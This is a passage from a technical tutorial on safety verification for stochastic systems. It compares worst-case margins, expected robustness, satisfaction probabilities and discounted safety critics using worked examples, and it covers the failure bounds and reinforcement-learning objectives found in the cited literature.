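The union bound can be very loose if disturbances at different times are related. Suppose the system in Example 11 draws its noise once and keeps the same value for all 1,000 steps. Its failure probability is 0.0019, but Tη for the ±3σ set is still 2.7. A similar method, which *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) describes as common, bounds the probability of failure at each time and applies the union bound to those probabilities. It gives 1.94 for Example 11, which is also useless because both bounds exceed 1.

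In *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods*, Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2017) use the version for independent disturbances to find states with a high probability of success. To guarantee 80% over T steps, they choose a set that contains each step's disturbance with probability 0.8^(1/T). Any state from which a controller can succeed against every disturbance in the set then gives at least an 80% probability of success. For Gaussian noise, the set is an ellipsoid, which must also grow with the number of noisy variables. Over five steps, their formula gives a radius of about 2.0 standard deviations for one variable and 3.1 for four.

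This calculation is faster than computing the probabilities on a grid. For a simple system with position and velocity, it took 0.98 seconds, while the grid took 8.16 seconds with 41 points per side and 59.76 seconds with 82. However, the faster method missed some states with a success probability above 80%, and it missed more of them as the horizon grew from one step to five. With much weaker noise, it missed very few.

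Many sets have the same probability of containing a disturbance, and some suit a given system better than others. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018), by the same researchers, therefore combines the results from several sets. It also proves a bound in the other direction. If failure is unavoidable whenever all T disturbances come from a given set, the failure probability is at least the probability of drawing from that set T times in a row.

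### Dynamic programming for the safety probability

An engineer can also compute the safety probability itself, by dynamic programming, which solves the problem for a short run and then extends it one step at a time. Let Sₙ(x) be the probability of staying safe from x over the next n steps. With no steps left, S₀(x) is 1 if x is acceptable and 0 if it is a failure. For longer runs,

Sₙ(x) = 0 if x is a failure, and otherwise Sₙ(x) = E[Sₙ₋₁(x′)].

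For example, the walker of Example 1 could instead start at margin 0, 1 or 2. Each entry in the table below is the average of the entries for the next higher and next lower margins in the row above, counting a failure as 0.

| Steps left | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 |

From margin 1, the system survives three steps with probability (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. Counting the paths confirms this, since only two of the eight fail, the two that begin with two steps down. In Example 11, every acceptable state has the same chance of staying safe, so each step multiplies the safety probability by 0.998065. After 1,000 steps it is 0.144, which agrees with the failure probability of 0.856.

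The recursion needs no discount. It starts from known values and stops after n steps, so it can't converge to a wrong solution, which can happen when solving the undiscounted equation for an endless run. If a controller chooses the actions, each step uses the action with the highest average. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove, under mild conditions, that no controller can do better, even one that remembers past states or chooses actions at random.

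With continuous states, the recursion would require a separate average at each of infinitely many points. A common approximation divides the safe region into cells and gives every point in a cell the highest failure probability in that cell, which yields a guaranteed lower bound on the safety probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian tested this on a system that starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. Each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The bound was 0.756 with cells 0.1 wide and 0.975 with cells 0.02 wide.

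A worst-case analysis of the same system gives a negative margin, even though the system is safe at least 97.5% of the time. If g(x) = 1 − |x| and disturbances can reach three standard deviations, ten pushes of 0.3 in the same direction move the state from 0.25 to 3.25, where the margin is −2.25. In Example 11, the worst-case margin over the disturbance set was positive, but the system usually failed.

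Using a worst-case set to bound the safety probability doesn't help much either. The system is guaranteed to stay safe through ten pushes only if each is at most 0.075, or 0.75 standard deviations. The noise stays within that range with probability 0.547 per step, so the method guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.547¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The bound is this low because the method counts a run as a possible failure as soon as one push exceeds 0.075, even if the others cancel it out.

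Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, avoid this by bounding how far the whole path can stray from the path that the system would follow without random noise. If the random path stays within a distance r of the noise-free path with probability 1 − δ, and the noise-free path always has a margin of at least r, then the system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. (The margin here is the distance to the failure set.)

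In the ten-step example, the noise-free path stays where it starts, so its margin is at least 0.75. The sum of the ten noise terms has standard deviation 0.316 and exceeds 0.75 in absolute value with probability 0.0177. Because the noise is symmetric, a reflection argument shows that the probability of the running sum exceeding 0.75 in absolute value at any of the ten steps is at most twice that. The system is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − 0.035 = 0.965, a far better guarantee than 0.2%.

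### Learning the probability from samples

Grids of cells become impractical with more than a few state variables, so researchers have looked for ways to learn the safety probability. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but whether a run stays safe is a product of values of 0 or 1, one for each step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) turns the product into a sum by adding a flag to the state that records whether the system has already failed, as So and colleagues later did. The system receives a penalty of 1 at its first failure only, so the expected total penalty is the failure probability. Huh and Yang's theory assumes that every run ends after a finite time.

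Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, add the remaining time to the state instead. They study systems that must reach a target before they fail, and they make both the target and the failure set absorbing. The reward is 1 if the system is in the target when time runs out, and 0 otherwise. A system in the target at the end must have reached it without failing first, so the expected total reward equals the probability of success. For pure safety, only the failure set is absorbing, and the reward is 1 if the system is still safe at the end.

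The discount factor can be 1 because the run has a fixed length and at most one reward. For a fixed policy, the learning equation also contains no minimum or maximum, so the critics U and W no longer differ.

Hoshino and Nakahira's algorithm first learns from sampled runs in the usual way, then gradually adds a penalty for violating the differential equation that the true probability must satisfy. They trained each method ten times on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a good controller every time but estimated the probabilities less accurately. A method based mainly on the differential equation failed in six runs. Their combined method succeeded in all ten and was about as accurate as the four successful runs of the equation-based method.

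They also applied it to a drifting car with eight variables, including the remaining time. The mean squared error, measured against simulated runs, was 0.0586, compared with 0.0636 and 0.0657 for two versions of ordinary reinforcement learning. An error of 0.0586 means the estimated probability is typically off by about 0.24. A critic with that error can distinguish states with a high probability from those with a very low one, but an engineer couldn't use it to check a 99% chance constraint.

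### The case for each

The main argument for a worst-case guarantee is that it needs no probability distribution. Probabilities of rare events depend heavily on details of the distribution that are hard to measure. In the version of Example 11 with the limit widened to 4.5σ, if the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineer's estimate, the failure probability over 1,000 steps rises from 0.68% to 4.2%. But still no disturbance of up to 4.42 times the estimated standard deviation causes a failure. Laurenti and Lahijanian acknowledge that the noise distribution is often itself uncertain, and they regard guarantees for that case as an open problem, especially when the noise isn't simply added to the state.

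However, a worst-case guarantee holds only for disturbances within its assumed set. In Example 11, about 93% of 1,000-step runs have at least one disturbance outside the ±3σ set, so the guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

The main argument for probabilities is that one very unlikely event doesn't decide the result. Liu and colleagues argue that worst-case methods don't apply to unbounded random disturbances, and that they can be far too cautious even for bounded ones, because the worst behaviour rarely happens. Worst-case margins over all Gaussian disturbances also can't rank designs. If the system in Example 11 had the same limit but a tenth of the noise, a failure would take a disturbance of 31 standard deviations, yet the worst-case margin would still be minus infinity.

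An engineer who has a distribution for only some of the disturbances can combine the two approaches. Liu and colleagues require a safety probability of at least 1 − δ for *every* sequence of bounded disturbances with unknown statistics, where the probability is taken over the random noise alone. For a drone, this could mean staying safe with 99.9% probability under random vibration, however the wind varies up to a stated speed. The adversarial critic of Rao and colleagues combines the two approaches similarly.

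## When the three summaries choose different actions

In most of the examples so far, the policy was fixed and the three summaries only described it. A controller can also use a summary to choose between actions, and the choice then depends on which summary it uses.

### Example 12: three actions and three winners

A system starts with margin 10 and has three actions, each leading in one step to an absorbing state. Action A gives margin +10 with probability 0.6 or −1 with probability 0.4. Action B gives +1 with probability 0.99 or −20 with probability 0.01. Action C gives −0.1 for certain. None of these margins is above 10, so M is simply the margin of the absorbing state, and the expected margins are

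A: 0.6·10 + 0.4·(−1) = 6 − 0.4 = 5.6

B: 0.99·1 + 0.01·(−20) = 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79

C: −0.1.

| Action | E[M] | Failure probability p | Worst-case margin | J at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 0.4 | −1 | 5.644 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.01 | −20 | 0.8821 |
| C | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.001 |

A has the highest average margin but fails in 40% of runs. B has the highest probability of being safe. C has the best worst-case margin, although it is sure to fail slightly. Choosing C is absurd if every negative margin is a crash, but easier to defend if −0.1 is a scratch and −20 is a fatal collision.

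The discounted values use the shortcut J = (1 − γ)·10 + γE[M]. For C at γ = 0.99, J is 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001, so a controller that accepts any action with a positive discounted value would accept C, which always fails. Discounting doesn't change the ranking, because the starting margin adds the same amount to every action's value. The critics U and W equal J here because the margin never rises.

### Adding a safe action

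A fourth action, S, always gives a margin of +0.05. Its failure probability is 0 and its worst-case margin is +0.05, so it ranks first by both safety probability and worst-case margin. By average margin, it ranks third, behind A and B.

The agreement between the probability and the worst case extends to any problem with a surely safe action, meaning one whose worst-case margin over all possible paths is non-negative. In such a problem, every action that maximises the worst-case margin also maximises the safety probability. The maximising action's worst-case margin is at least as large as the surely safe action's, so it is also non-negative. None of its possible paths fails, so its safety probability is 1, the highest possible. The same proof works for whole policies. It requires the worst case over every possible path, not only over a chosen disturbance set as in Example 11.

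An action can have the highest safety probability without having the highest worst-case margin. Suppose another action gives a margin of +10 or +0.01 with equal probability. It never fails, so it ties with S on safety probability, but its worst-case margin is lower. Its expected margin is 5.005, and an engineer might reasonably use the average to break the tie in its favour, because when neither action can fail, there are no failures for a large margin to offset.

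### The average under a 1% limit

A common compromise is to maximise the average margin subject to a chance constraint. In Example 12 without S, a 1% limit on the probability of failure leaves only B. Adding S doesn't change the choice, because B still meets the limit and has the higher average, 0.79 against 0.05. The controller therefore chooses B, which has a 1% chance of a margin of −20, even though S is certain to be safe.

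If the probability of failure is limited to 0.5%, S is the only single action allowed. But a controller that may choose at random can take B or S with equal probability, which fails 0.5% of the time and has an expected margin of 0.42. Without S, no choice meets the limit, because every mixture of A, B and C fails at least 1% of the time.

A designer can also subtract a penalty λp from the expected margin. With all four actions available, A has the highest score when λ is below about 12.3, B when λ is between about 12.3 and 74, and S when λ is above 74. Choosing λ sensibly therefore requires some knowledge of the margins.

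A learner that maximises reward under a probability limit tends to take as much risk as the limit allows. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) tested this on a simulated agent whose moves went as intended 90% of the time. The agent had to collect reward while meeting a timed requirement with at least a set probability. An earlier method met the requirement more often than necessary, while the paper's method kept the rate close to the required level and balanced it against reward. The paper's theorem guarantees the required probability only with high confidence, not with certainty.

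### A theorem in favour of the average

The case for maximising the average margin goes back to *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015), which argued that this is typically more effective than maximising the satisfaction probability. One of its reasons is that when no policy can meet a requirement, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, but the average margin still favours the policy that comes closest.

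They also stated a theorem for requirements of the form "eventually reach the target", where a path's robustness is its highest margin. They divide the state space into cells and let each state be a short history of visited cells. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Each state lies either entirely inside the target or entirely outside it.
2. Robustness has a lower and an upper limit.
3. A state that is nearer to the target, or deeper inside it, is at least as likely to exceed any given level of robustness. Distance here is the number of moves between states.

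The theorem's conclusion is that a policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability.

For the proof, let s be the satisfaction probability, a the average robustness of successful runs, and −b that of failing runs. Then

expected robustness = s·a − (1 − s)·b.

Jones and colleagues differentiate the average with respect to s and get a + b, which is positive. They conclude that a policy that raises the average also raises s. But the derivative treats a and b as fixed, and changing the policy usually changes them too.

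A one-step task breaks the theorem. A robot stands just outside the target, with robustness −1. Moving left takes it to a target cell with robustness 10 with probability 0.6, and moving right takes it to a target cell with robustness 1 with probability 0.99. If a move fails, the robot stays where it is. The expected values are

left: 0.6·10 − 0.4·1 = 5.6

right: 0.99·1 − 0.01·1 = 0.98.

Going left has the higher average but succeeds 60% of the time instead of 99%. All three assumptions hold. Both target cells have higher robustness than the start, and the third assumption doesn't apply between them because they are equally deep. The theorem is therefore false as stated, but its conclusion holds if every policy has the same a and b, as when all successes share one margin and all failures share another.

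### "Always" requirements

Jones and colleagues left out "always" requirements for lack of space. Safety requirements are of this kind, and for them the robustness of a path is M. Example 12 shows that the result doesn't extend to these requirements, since A has a better average than B but fails 40 times as often.

The example can satisfy the same three assumptions if the acceptable states replace the target. Each state is either acceptable or a failure, and the margins lie between −20 and 10. Under the third assumption, deeper acceptable states must have margins at least as high as shallower ones. The start has margin 10 but borders failure states, so it is as shallow as an acceptable state can be. If the state with margin 1 also borders a failure state, it is equally shallow, so its lower margin doesn't violate the assumption.

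Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the satisfaction probability because expected robustness may favour policies that do very well on a few paths and often fail on the rest. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin, and otherwise fails slightly, can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin. Actions A and S in Example 12 are such a pair.

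*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* still derives what it calls a loose lower bound on the satisfaction probability from the average. In Example 12, failing paths have margins below 0 and safe paths have margins of at most 10, so the safety probability is at least E[M]/10. This gives 0.56 for A, where the true value is 0.6, and 0.079 for B, where it is 0.99. The bound is correct for both actions but ranks A above B, even though B is more likely to be safe.

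### Learning rules that change the objective

Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, but expected robustness is the average of a minimum or maximum, so it has to be rewritten first. The two early methods for doing this both change what the learner maximises.

Jones and colleagues replaced the sum in the update with a maximum. Their equation has the form of critic W, with a maximum in place of the minimum, and it has the same defect. Suppose a path has margins −1 and then −3, and ends at a margin of −3 or 2 with equal probability. The highest margin on the path is −1 or 2, so the expected robustness is 0.5. Without a discount, the equation gives −0.5 at the second state and max{−1, −0.5} = −0.5 at the first, instead of 0.5.

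A year later, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used a smooth approximation instead. For n margins g₁ to gₙ and a positive number β, it reads

min{g₁, …, gₙ} ≈ −(1/β)·log(e^(−βg₁) + … + e^(−βgₙ)).

The approximation is never above the true minimum and is below it by at most (log n)/β. The paper then drops the logarithm, which leaves a sum that Q-learning can handle, with a reward of −e^(−βg) at each step. Its theorem states that the best policy for this sum has an expected robustness at most (log n)/β below the best possible, and that the same bound holds for the satisfaction probability. In Example 12, with two states and β = 50, the bound is 0.014.

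The proof relies on the logarithm being an increasing function, so that removing it shouldn't change which policy is best. That is true when each policy gives a single number, but it can fail when each policy gives a random number and we compare averages. At β = 50, the expected costs in Example 12 are

A: 0.4·e⁵⁰ ≈ 2·10²¹

B: 0.01·e¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2·10⁴³²

C: e⁵ ≈ 148.

The start adds a negligible e⁻⁵⁰⁰ to each. The learner would choose C, whose expected margin is 5.7 below A's, not 0.014 below. The theorem therefore fails for random systems, although it holds for deterministic ones.

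Taking the logarithm of each expected cost and dividing by −50 converts the costs back into margins of −0.98, −19.9 and −0.1, which are almost exactly the worst-case margins. A larger β brings the approximation closer to the true minimum on each path, but it also moves the objective from the average towards the worst case. In Example 12, C ranks above A once β exceeds about 1.02.

For "eventually" requirements, the exponential has the opposite sign, so the best outcome dominates. In the robot task above, moving left would still be chosen at β = 50 if it succeeded only once in a thousand tries, even though its expected robustness would then be −0.989.

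The version for satisfaction probability replaces each margin with 1 or 0. For an "always" requirement, a failing step then adds a penalty of 1 and an acceptable step adds almost none, so the learner minimises the expected number of failing steps. It would choose a 40% chance of one failing step (0.4 expected) over a 5% chance of ten (0.5 expected).

### What happened in training

Both groups compared the two objectives on simulated robots moving around a grid with some random error. The robot had to get to a region within a time limit in the reaching tasks, and keep visiting two regions in the patrol tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) later ran similar tasks in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, with versions of both objectives that also allow for delays. In the table, "probability" and "average" are the objectives the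 learners were meant to maximise.

| Study and task | Training episodes | Requirement met: probability | Requirement met: average | Mean robustness: probability | Mean robustness: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, reaching | 300 | 100% | 100% | 0.2287 | 0.2617 |
| Jones and colleagues, patrol | 1,200 | 0% | 100% | −0.6432 | 0.1052 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, reaching | 1,700 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.523 | 1.497 |
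| Aksaray and colleagues, patrol | 2,000 | 73.2% | 93.6% | 0.084 | 0.422 |
| Wang and colleagues, reaching | 10,000 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 0.994 | 1.274 |
| Wang and colleagues, patrol | 10,000 | 64.8% | 65.7% | 0.043 | 0.079 |

In the first two studies, training on the average was at least as good on both measures in every task, and much better on the patrol task. Both groups explain this by partial credit. A learner with a yes-or-no reward gets the same reward for nearly succeeding as for failing badly, so it searches at random until it happens to succeed. If random behaviour met the requirement once in 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one success in 1,200 episodes would be only 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11%. With robustness as the reward, a path that comes closer to succeeding earns more, so the learner can improve before its first success.

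The patrol result of 0% against 100% is therefore evidence about the search for a policy. A policy that maximised the satisfaction probability could not have a lower probability than any other policy, but Jones and colleagues say that finding such a policy is guaranteed only with unlimited training. With more training, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success rates. They attribute this largely to the exponential approximation, which makes the two rewards numerically similar when β is large.

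The average was also unlikely to mislead in these tasks. In the patrol task of Aksaray and colleagues, each region was a single cell of width 1 and the margin was measured at the centre of a cell, so every successful run had a robustness of exactly 0.5. No policy could offset frequent failure with a large margin on success, as action A does. Margins could vary in their reaching task, but both policies succeeded almost every time. Jones and colleagues explain that in their own reaching task, paths deep inside a region were both more robust and more likely to succeed.

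### Newer comparisons

Robustness has remained a useful training signal for harder tasks. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones and a robot arm on a smoothed version of expected robustness. They computed how a small change in each action would change the robustness of the whole path, and used this to improve 64 policies together. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a dense reward, a hand-designed or automatically designed score for progress at every step.

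In one task, a drone had to wait in one region, enter another within two seconds and then return home. Robustness training succeeded in 87.67% of tests, and training with the dense reward in 45.17%. When the drone had to hit a ball into a target, the success rates were 11.30% and 0%. Each rate is an average over six training runs, tested from 1,000 new starting conditions.

However, robustness training never succeeded on the waiting task with one policy instead of 64, so the objective was not enough by itself. Zheng and colleagues also didn't compare expected robustness with satisfaction probability as objectives. Their results therefore show that robustness can beat a dense reward, but not that maximising robustness is the best way to make success likely.

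Bozkurt and colleagues tested a yes-or-no signal using a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through the requirement and gives rewards along the way. One version used only whether each condition within the requirement was met, and the other also used the margin. The comparison learners received robustness as their reward and had either a record of past observations or a network with memory.

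In five simulated environments, the system had to visit a region on the right and then one on the left while staying within a safe interval. Both reward machines soon met this requirement every time, but the robustness-trained learners matched them in only one environment. When Bozkurt and colleagues added a rule to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, the robustness-trained learners did much worse, while both reward machines stayed at or near their best possible success rate.

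The two versions of the reward machine had similar success rates, though the one that used margins usually succeeded by more. A learner can therefore get partial credit for progress through the task without being rewarded for large margins. The comparison with the robustness-trained learners is less clear, because the reward machines also gave the policy a better memory. Bozkurt and colleagues also counted every negative robustness score as 0 in their averages, so those averages don't show how severe the failures were.

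### From a training signal to a guarantee

A good training signal helps a learner find policies that work, but it doesn't measure how often the final policy fails. In Example 12, robustness rewards would help a learner improve on C, but further training would then make the learner more likely to choose A over B. An engineer could instead save several policies during training and choose the one that fails least often.

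Bozkurt and colleagues prove a guarantee only for policies whose expected return is exactly 1, the highest possible. Such a policy meets the requirement with probability 1, but a finite number of tests can't confirm that a policy has that expected return.

Tests can still put an upper bound on the failure probability. Jones and colleagues ran each trained policy 500 times on the reaching task without a failure. If the runs are independent and the true failure probability is p, the chance of 500 runs without a failure is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.006. The failure probability is therefore below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. That is enough for a 99% chance constraint but not for a 99.9% one, which would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

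The runs must also be new. If an engineer picks the best of 64 policies by its results on a set of tests, those results tend to overstate its performance. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by selecting on one set of cases and testing on another. The resulting success rates still apply only to conditions like those in the tests. In their 60 flights with a real drone, a policy trained in simulation succeeded 37 times at avoiding a region and then staying inside it.

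## Which inequalities hold and which fail

The summaries and critics from the earlier examples always fall in the same order. For a fixed policy and bounded margins,

worst-case margin ≤ E[M] ≤ R ≤ J ≤ W ≤ U ≤ present margin.

The earlier sections proved the middle of this chain, from R to U. The other three links are short:

- An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so E[M] is at least the worst-case margin over all paths that can occur.
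- The lowest margin before a random stop is at least the lowest margin on the whole path, so R is at least E[M].
- U averages the present margin with a minimum that can't exceed it, so U is at most the present margin.

Take the system that starts at margin 1, where a fair coin leads either to an absorbing state with margin 5 or to the second state of Example 9. At γ = 0.9, the chain reads

−2 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.3925 ≤ 0.4375 ≤ 0.8875 ≤ 1 ≤ 1.

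The first inequality can fail if the worst case covers only a chosen set of disturbances. In Example 11, the worst-case margin over ±3σ is +0.1σ, but E[M] over 1,000 steps is about −0.3σ.

### Which conclusions are valid

If one number in the chain is non-negative, so is every number to its right, and if one is negative, so is every number to its left. Neither rule holds in the opposite direction, and each example contradicts at least one conclusion that might seem natural.

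| If | Then | Holds? | Broken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst-case margin over all possible paths is ≥ 0 | The safety probability is 1 | Yes | – |
| The safety probability is 1 | The worst-case margin over all possible paths is ≥ 0 | Yes, in a finite Markov chain | – |
| E[M], R, J, W or U is negative | Failure is possible | Yes | – |
| E[M] is positive | No path fails | No | Example 1 |
| E[M] is positive | Failure is less likely than not | No | Example 2 |
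| The system meets a 99% chance constraint | E[M] is ≥ 0 | No | Example 3 |
| The average margin is positive at every step | E[M] is positive | No | Example 4 |
| R or J is positive | E[M] is positive | No | Example 5 |
| U is positive | Eventual failure is unlikely | No | Example 6 |
| J is positive | R is positive | No | Example 7 |
| U is positive | W is positive | No | Example 8 |
| W is positive | J is positive | No | Example 9 |
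| An action has a positive critic value | The action is sure to be safe | No | Example 10 |
| The worst-case margin over a disturbance set is positive | Failure is unlikely | No | Example 11 |
| One action has a higher E[M] than another | It is less likely to fail | No | Example 12 |

### Bounds from the expected margin

We can infer little about the failure probability p from the sign of E[M], but more from its size if we know the range of the margins. Let e = E[M], let G be the highest margin and −L the lowest, and suppose every failure state has margin at most −δ, where δ > 0.

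Safe paths have M at most G, and failing paths have M at most −δ. Therefore

e ≤ (1 − p)·G − p·δ = G − (G + δ)p,

and rearranging gives

p ≤ (G − e)/(G + δ).

In Example 2, G is 10, δ is 1 and e is 0.1, so the bound is 9.9/11 = 0.9, which equals the true failure probability. No better bound is possible from these three numbers alone.

M can't exceed the starting margin, so we can use the starting margin as G. In Example 9 this lowers the bound from 3.5/5 = 0.7 to 1.5/3 = 0.5, the exact answer.

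For a lower bound, note that safe paths have M at least 0 and failing paths have M at least −L, so e ≥ −pL. If e is negative, this gives

p ≥ −e/L.

If R, J, W or U has a negative value v, then p ≥ −v/L also holds, because e is at most v. In Example 3, where p is 1%, the lower bound is 1.01/200, or about 0.5%, from E[M] and 0.4% from J at γ = 0.9.

The upper bound is rarely enough for a strict requirement. With G = 10 and δ = 1, it guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% only if the expected margin is at least 9.89. A system whose margin is always 5 is safe, but the bound only shows that its failure probability is at most 5/11, or about 45%.

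Scoring every safe path as 0 removes this problem. If s is the average of the remaining negative margins, then

−s/L ≤ p ≤ −s/δ.

The bounds on failure probability are tighter when failures vary less in depth. If failures have margins between −1 and −20, action A in Example 12, with s = −0.4, has a failure probability between 2% and 40%. Action B, with s = −0.2, has a failure probability between 1% and 20%. The true values are 40% for A, the top of its range, and 1% for B, the bottom of its range.

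These upper bounds are cases of Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity with average m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple decision problem in which many runs exceed a limit that holds on average. Each move to the left adds one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move to the right ends the run. If the average damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage exceeds 5 in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, of runs, while Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of about 83%. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times.

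### Adding the variance

Cantelli's inequality uses the variance of M as well as its average. It states that the probability of falling at least t below the average is at most

variance/(variance + t²).

If the average margin e is positive, a failing path has a margin M below 0 and so falls more than e below the average. In Example 2 the variance is 0.1·0.9·11² = 10.89, so the upper bound on the failure probability is 10.89/(10.89 + 0.1²), or about 0.999. This is looser than the bound of 0.9 we found without using the variance.

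But failures have margins of −1 or lower, which this calculation does not use. A failing path is therefore at least e + δ = 1.1 below the average, and the bound becomes 10.89/(10.89 + 1.1²) = 0.9.

The next table uses the starting margin as G and each system's own δ.

| System | True p | Bound from E[M] and the range | Cantelli | Cantelli with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.150 | 0.096 |
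| Example 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Example 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | none, since e is negative | 0.01 |
| Example 12, action B | 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.875 | 0.01 |

Cantelli's inequality with δ is exact in the last three rows because M takes only two values in each. In Example 1, M takes seven values, and the bound is about six times the true value. The inequality also requires the variance of M, which none of the safety critics provides.

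Some bounds use only what happens in a single step. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, derive one from Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a random process can drift when its jumps and their variance are limited. The walker of Example 1 moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, so its total variance over six steps is 6. Their formula gives

(6/11)¹¹·e⁵ ≈ 0.189,

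where e is now the base of natural logarithms. An older bound, which they compare with theirs, also needs an upper limit on the margin. The walker can't get above 11 in six steps, and the older bound is 1 − 5/11, or about 0.545. Both are weaker than the 0.096 in the table, but neither requires any knowledge of the distribution of M.

### A positive critic doesn't limit eventual failure

If U is positive but below G, it gives no upper bound better than 1 on the probability of failure over an endless run. The system of Example 6 shows this for any value u between 0 and G if its acceptable state has a margin a slightly above u. With no risk of failure, U would be a. As the risk per step h increases from 0, U falls continuously, so some positive h makes U exactly u, and any positive h makes eventual failure certain.

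For example, with a = 1, δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a risk of about five in a million per step gives U = 0.999.

### Failure within T steps

U does limit the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. The proof follows the amount by which U falls short of G,

F(x) = G − U(x).

F is never negative, and in a failure state it is at least G + δ. In the equation for U, replacing g(x) with G and the minimum with its second term can only raise the right-hand side, so

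U(x) ≤ (1 − γ)G + γE[U(x′)].

Subtracting both sides from G gives F(x) ≥ γE[F(x′)]. The quantity γᵏF(xₖ) therefore never rises on average from one step to the next.

Now follow a run until it fails or completes T steps, whichever comes first. The average of γᵏF(xₖ) at that point is at most its starting value, G − U(x₀). In runs that have failed, it is at least γᵀ(G + δ), and in the others it is at least 0. It follows that

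P(failure within T steps) ≤ γ^(−T)·(G − U)/(G + δ),

where U is the value at the start. A process that is non-negative and never rises on average is called a non-negative supermartingale. The older bound that Cosner and colleagues compare with theirs rests on the same idea, in a form known as Ville's inequality.

In Example 6, with γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, U is about 0.82 and the bound for 100 steps is

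2.732·(1 − 0.82)/2 ≈ 0.246.

The true probability is 0.095. From T = 240 onwards the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, although the true probability at T = 240 is only about 0.21. In Example 5 the bound is exact, since it reaches 1 at the step when failure is certain.

With G = δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, certifying a failure probability of at most 1% over 100 steps requires

U ≥ 1 − 0.01·2/2.732 ≈ 0.9927.

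When transitions are random, the sign of the critic alone guarantees little in the safe sets of Rao and colleagues. A value of U = 0 guarantees only that the probability of failing at the next step is at most 50.5%, and after 69 steps it guarantees nothing.

The discount factor should suit the length of the run. At γ = 0.9, the same 1% requirement over 100 steps would need U to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of 1. If failures are rare, a good γ in Example 6 makes 1/(1 − γ) about equal to T. The bound is then about 2.7 times the true probability.

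The bound still holds if W or J replaces U, but it is weaker because both are lower than U. U is the least cautious critic, yet it gives the strongest bound because G already allows for the large margins that inflate U.

R can do better still, because it allows the present margin g to replace G. A run lasts until a failure at step k with probability γᵏ, and its recorded margin is then at most −δ. Otherwise the recorded margin is at most g. Therefore

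P(failure within T steps) ≤ γ^(−T)·(g − R)/(g + δ).

For Example 9 at γ = 0.9 and T = 2, this gives (1.215/3)/0.81 = 0.5, the exact answer. The bound from U is 0.549.

### The same factor in cost constraints

The factor γ^(−T) comes from undoing the discount on a failure at step T, so it also appears in methods that add up costs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives each failing step a cost of nearly 1 and each acceptable step a small credit equal to the permitted failure probability divided by the number of time points. If there is no discounting and the average total is at most 0, the failure probability is within the permitted level.

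With discounting, the guaranteed bound can be higher than the target. For a 1% target, 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the paper's formula guarantees only 1.72%. The paper still uses a discount because discounting worked better in its experiments, and it shows how to reduce the credit so that the 1% guarantee holds again.

The condition from Mestres and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary. A run with ten failing steps counts about ten times as much as a run with one under one constraint, but each counts as a single failed run under the other. Mestres and colleagues therefore stress that the two constraints are not equivalent.

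A limit on the average share of failing steps can also be too weak. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains that a high average share of acceptable steps is necessary for safe runs but doesn't guarantee them. In Example 4, 90% of steps are acceptable on average, but only 35% of runs are safe. To guarantee that at least 99% of ten-step runs are safe, the average share of failing steps would have to be at most 0.1%.

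### Using the critic in every state

The bound from U needs only its value at the start. An engineer who knows U in every acceptable state can sometimes get a much better bound from a barrier function, which is a function that is never negative and is at least 1 in every failure state. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that the probability of failure within T steps is at most

η + βT,

where η is the barrier function's value at the start and β is its largest average increase in one step from any acceptable state.

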